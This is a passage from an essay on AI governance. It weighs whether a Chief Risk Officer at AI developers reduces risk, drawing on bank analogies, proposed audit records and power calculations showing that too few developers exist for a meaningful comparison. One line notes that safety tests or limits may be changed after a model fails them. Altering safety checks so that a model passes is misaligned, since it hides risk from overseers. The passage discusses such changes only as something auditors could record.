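| Direct access to the board | Seven banks in Aebi and colleagues' study; interviews with committee chairs | Weak |
| Protection from dismissal | None of the bank studies tests it | Argument only |

The evidence is strongest for the power to delay a model, but only by analogy with banks. The risk managers Berg studied used their power to refuse, while those at Credit Suisse held back for fear of losing a client. Power seems to work when the people who hold it have a reason to use it, so a developer should probably combine the power to delay with pay that rewards using it well.

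The argument for protecting a CRO from dismissal is that people speak more freely when their boss can't fire them for it. This protection wouldn't stop a CRO from resigning. OpenAI announced in July 2026 that a top safety and policy executive was leaving, one of a series of departures that Chang describes. A company could require the risk committee to interview any departing CRO in private, so that directors hear about a dispute whether the CRO resigns or is fired.

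### What developers could measure

When Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's safety committee, he wrote that people should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", as Raj reports. A developer with a CRO could give an outside auditor three kinds of record:

- How often the CRO objected to a plan, and how often executives or directors overruled the objection.
- Which models the company delayed, for how long, and what it changed before going ahead.
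- How many serious incidents its models caused, including those during testing.

Each of these numbers can mislead on its own. If nobody overrules the CRO, executives may be listening, or the CRO may raise only objections that executives already agree with. A company with no delays may have a powerless CRO, or one whose presence stops researchers from proposing dangerous plans. The number of incidents may rise because a new CRO finds incidents the company used to miss. The count also depends on how much the company uses its models. If its agents work three times as many hours and cause twice as many incidents, the rate per hour has fallen by a third.

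Combining the records can help show whether the CRO identifies dangerous plans. Suppose a CRO objects to 40 plans over several years. Executives change 30 and go ahead with the other ten, four of which cause a serious incident. If only 5% of the plans the CRO didn't oppose cause one, the CRO's warnings contain useful information. If the rates are about the same, the CRO is delaying work without picking out the dangerous plans. To compare the rates, an auditor would have to see every objection, including those that weren't followed by an incident.

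Auditors should also record changes to a safety test or limit after a model fails it, because a count of breaches would not show these changes.

### Too few developers to compare

Even with good records, researchers could not learn much by comparing developers that have a CRO with developers that don't. The usual formula for the number of companies they would need in each group is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 16 / *d*²

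Here *d* is the CRO's effect divided by the standard deviation between companies. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 comes from requiring an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 developers that have published such a policy. If six of them had a CRO and six did not, the smallest effect a study could reliably detect would be

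*d* = √(16 / 6) ≈ 1.6 standard deviations

The formula is slightly optimistic for such small groups, and a more exact calculation gives about 1.8.

That is a huge effect. Suppose developers have an average of 20 serious incidents a year, with a standard deviation of eight. A CRO would have to prevent about 13 of the 20 for the study to detect the effect reliably. To detect a reduction of four incidents, which would be well worth having, researchers would need 64 developers in each group. To detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, or fewer than two incidents a year, they would need 400 in each group.

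The real situation is worse, because only Anthropic has a clear equivalent of a CRO. With one developer in one group and 11 in the other, the smallest detectable effect is

*d* = 2.8 × √(1/1 + 1/11) ≈ 2.9 standard deviations

In the example, this is 23 incidents a year, more than the average developer has, so the effect of a CRO who prevented every incident could still go undetected.

Following each developer over many models would help less than it seems. Suppose six developers with a CRO and six without each release ten models. That makes 60 models in each group, but models from the same company share staff, methods and culture. If the correlation between their results is 0.5, ten models from one company provide only as much information as

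10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 1.8

independent ones. Each group of 60 then counts as about 11, and the smallest detectable effect is still 1.2 standard deviations, now measured between models.

A developer could learn more by experimenting on the many minor decisions it makes, such as whether to give an agent access to another internal system. Schuett points out that researchers can't feasibly run randomized trials on how a whole company is organized, but a developer could randomly send half of these decisions to the CRO's team for approval and leave the rest to the usual managers. It could then compare how many in each half cause problems. With 400 decisions in each half and mostly independent results, it could detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations.

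Such a trial would be similar in design to Berg's study and have the same limitation. It could show that the CRO's team catches ordinary mistakes, but a company could not randomly exempt its most dangerous models from review, and it most needs a CRO for decisions about those models.
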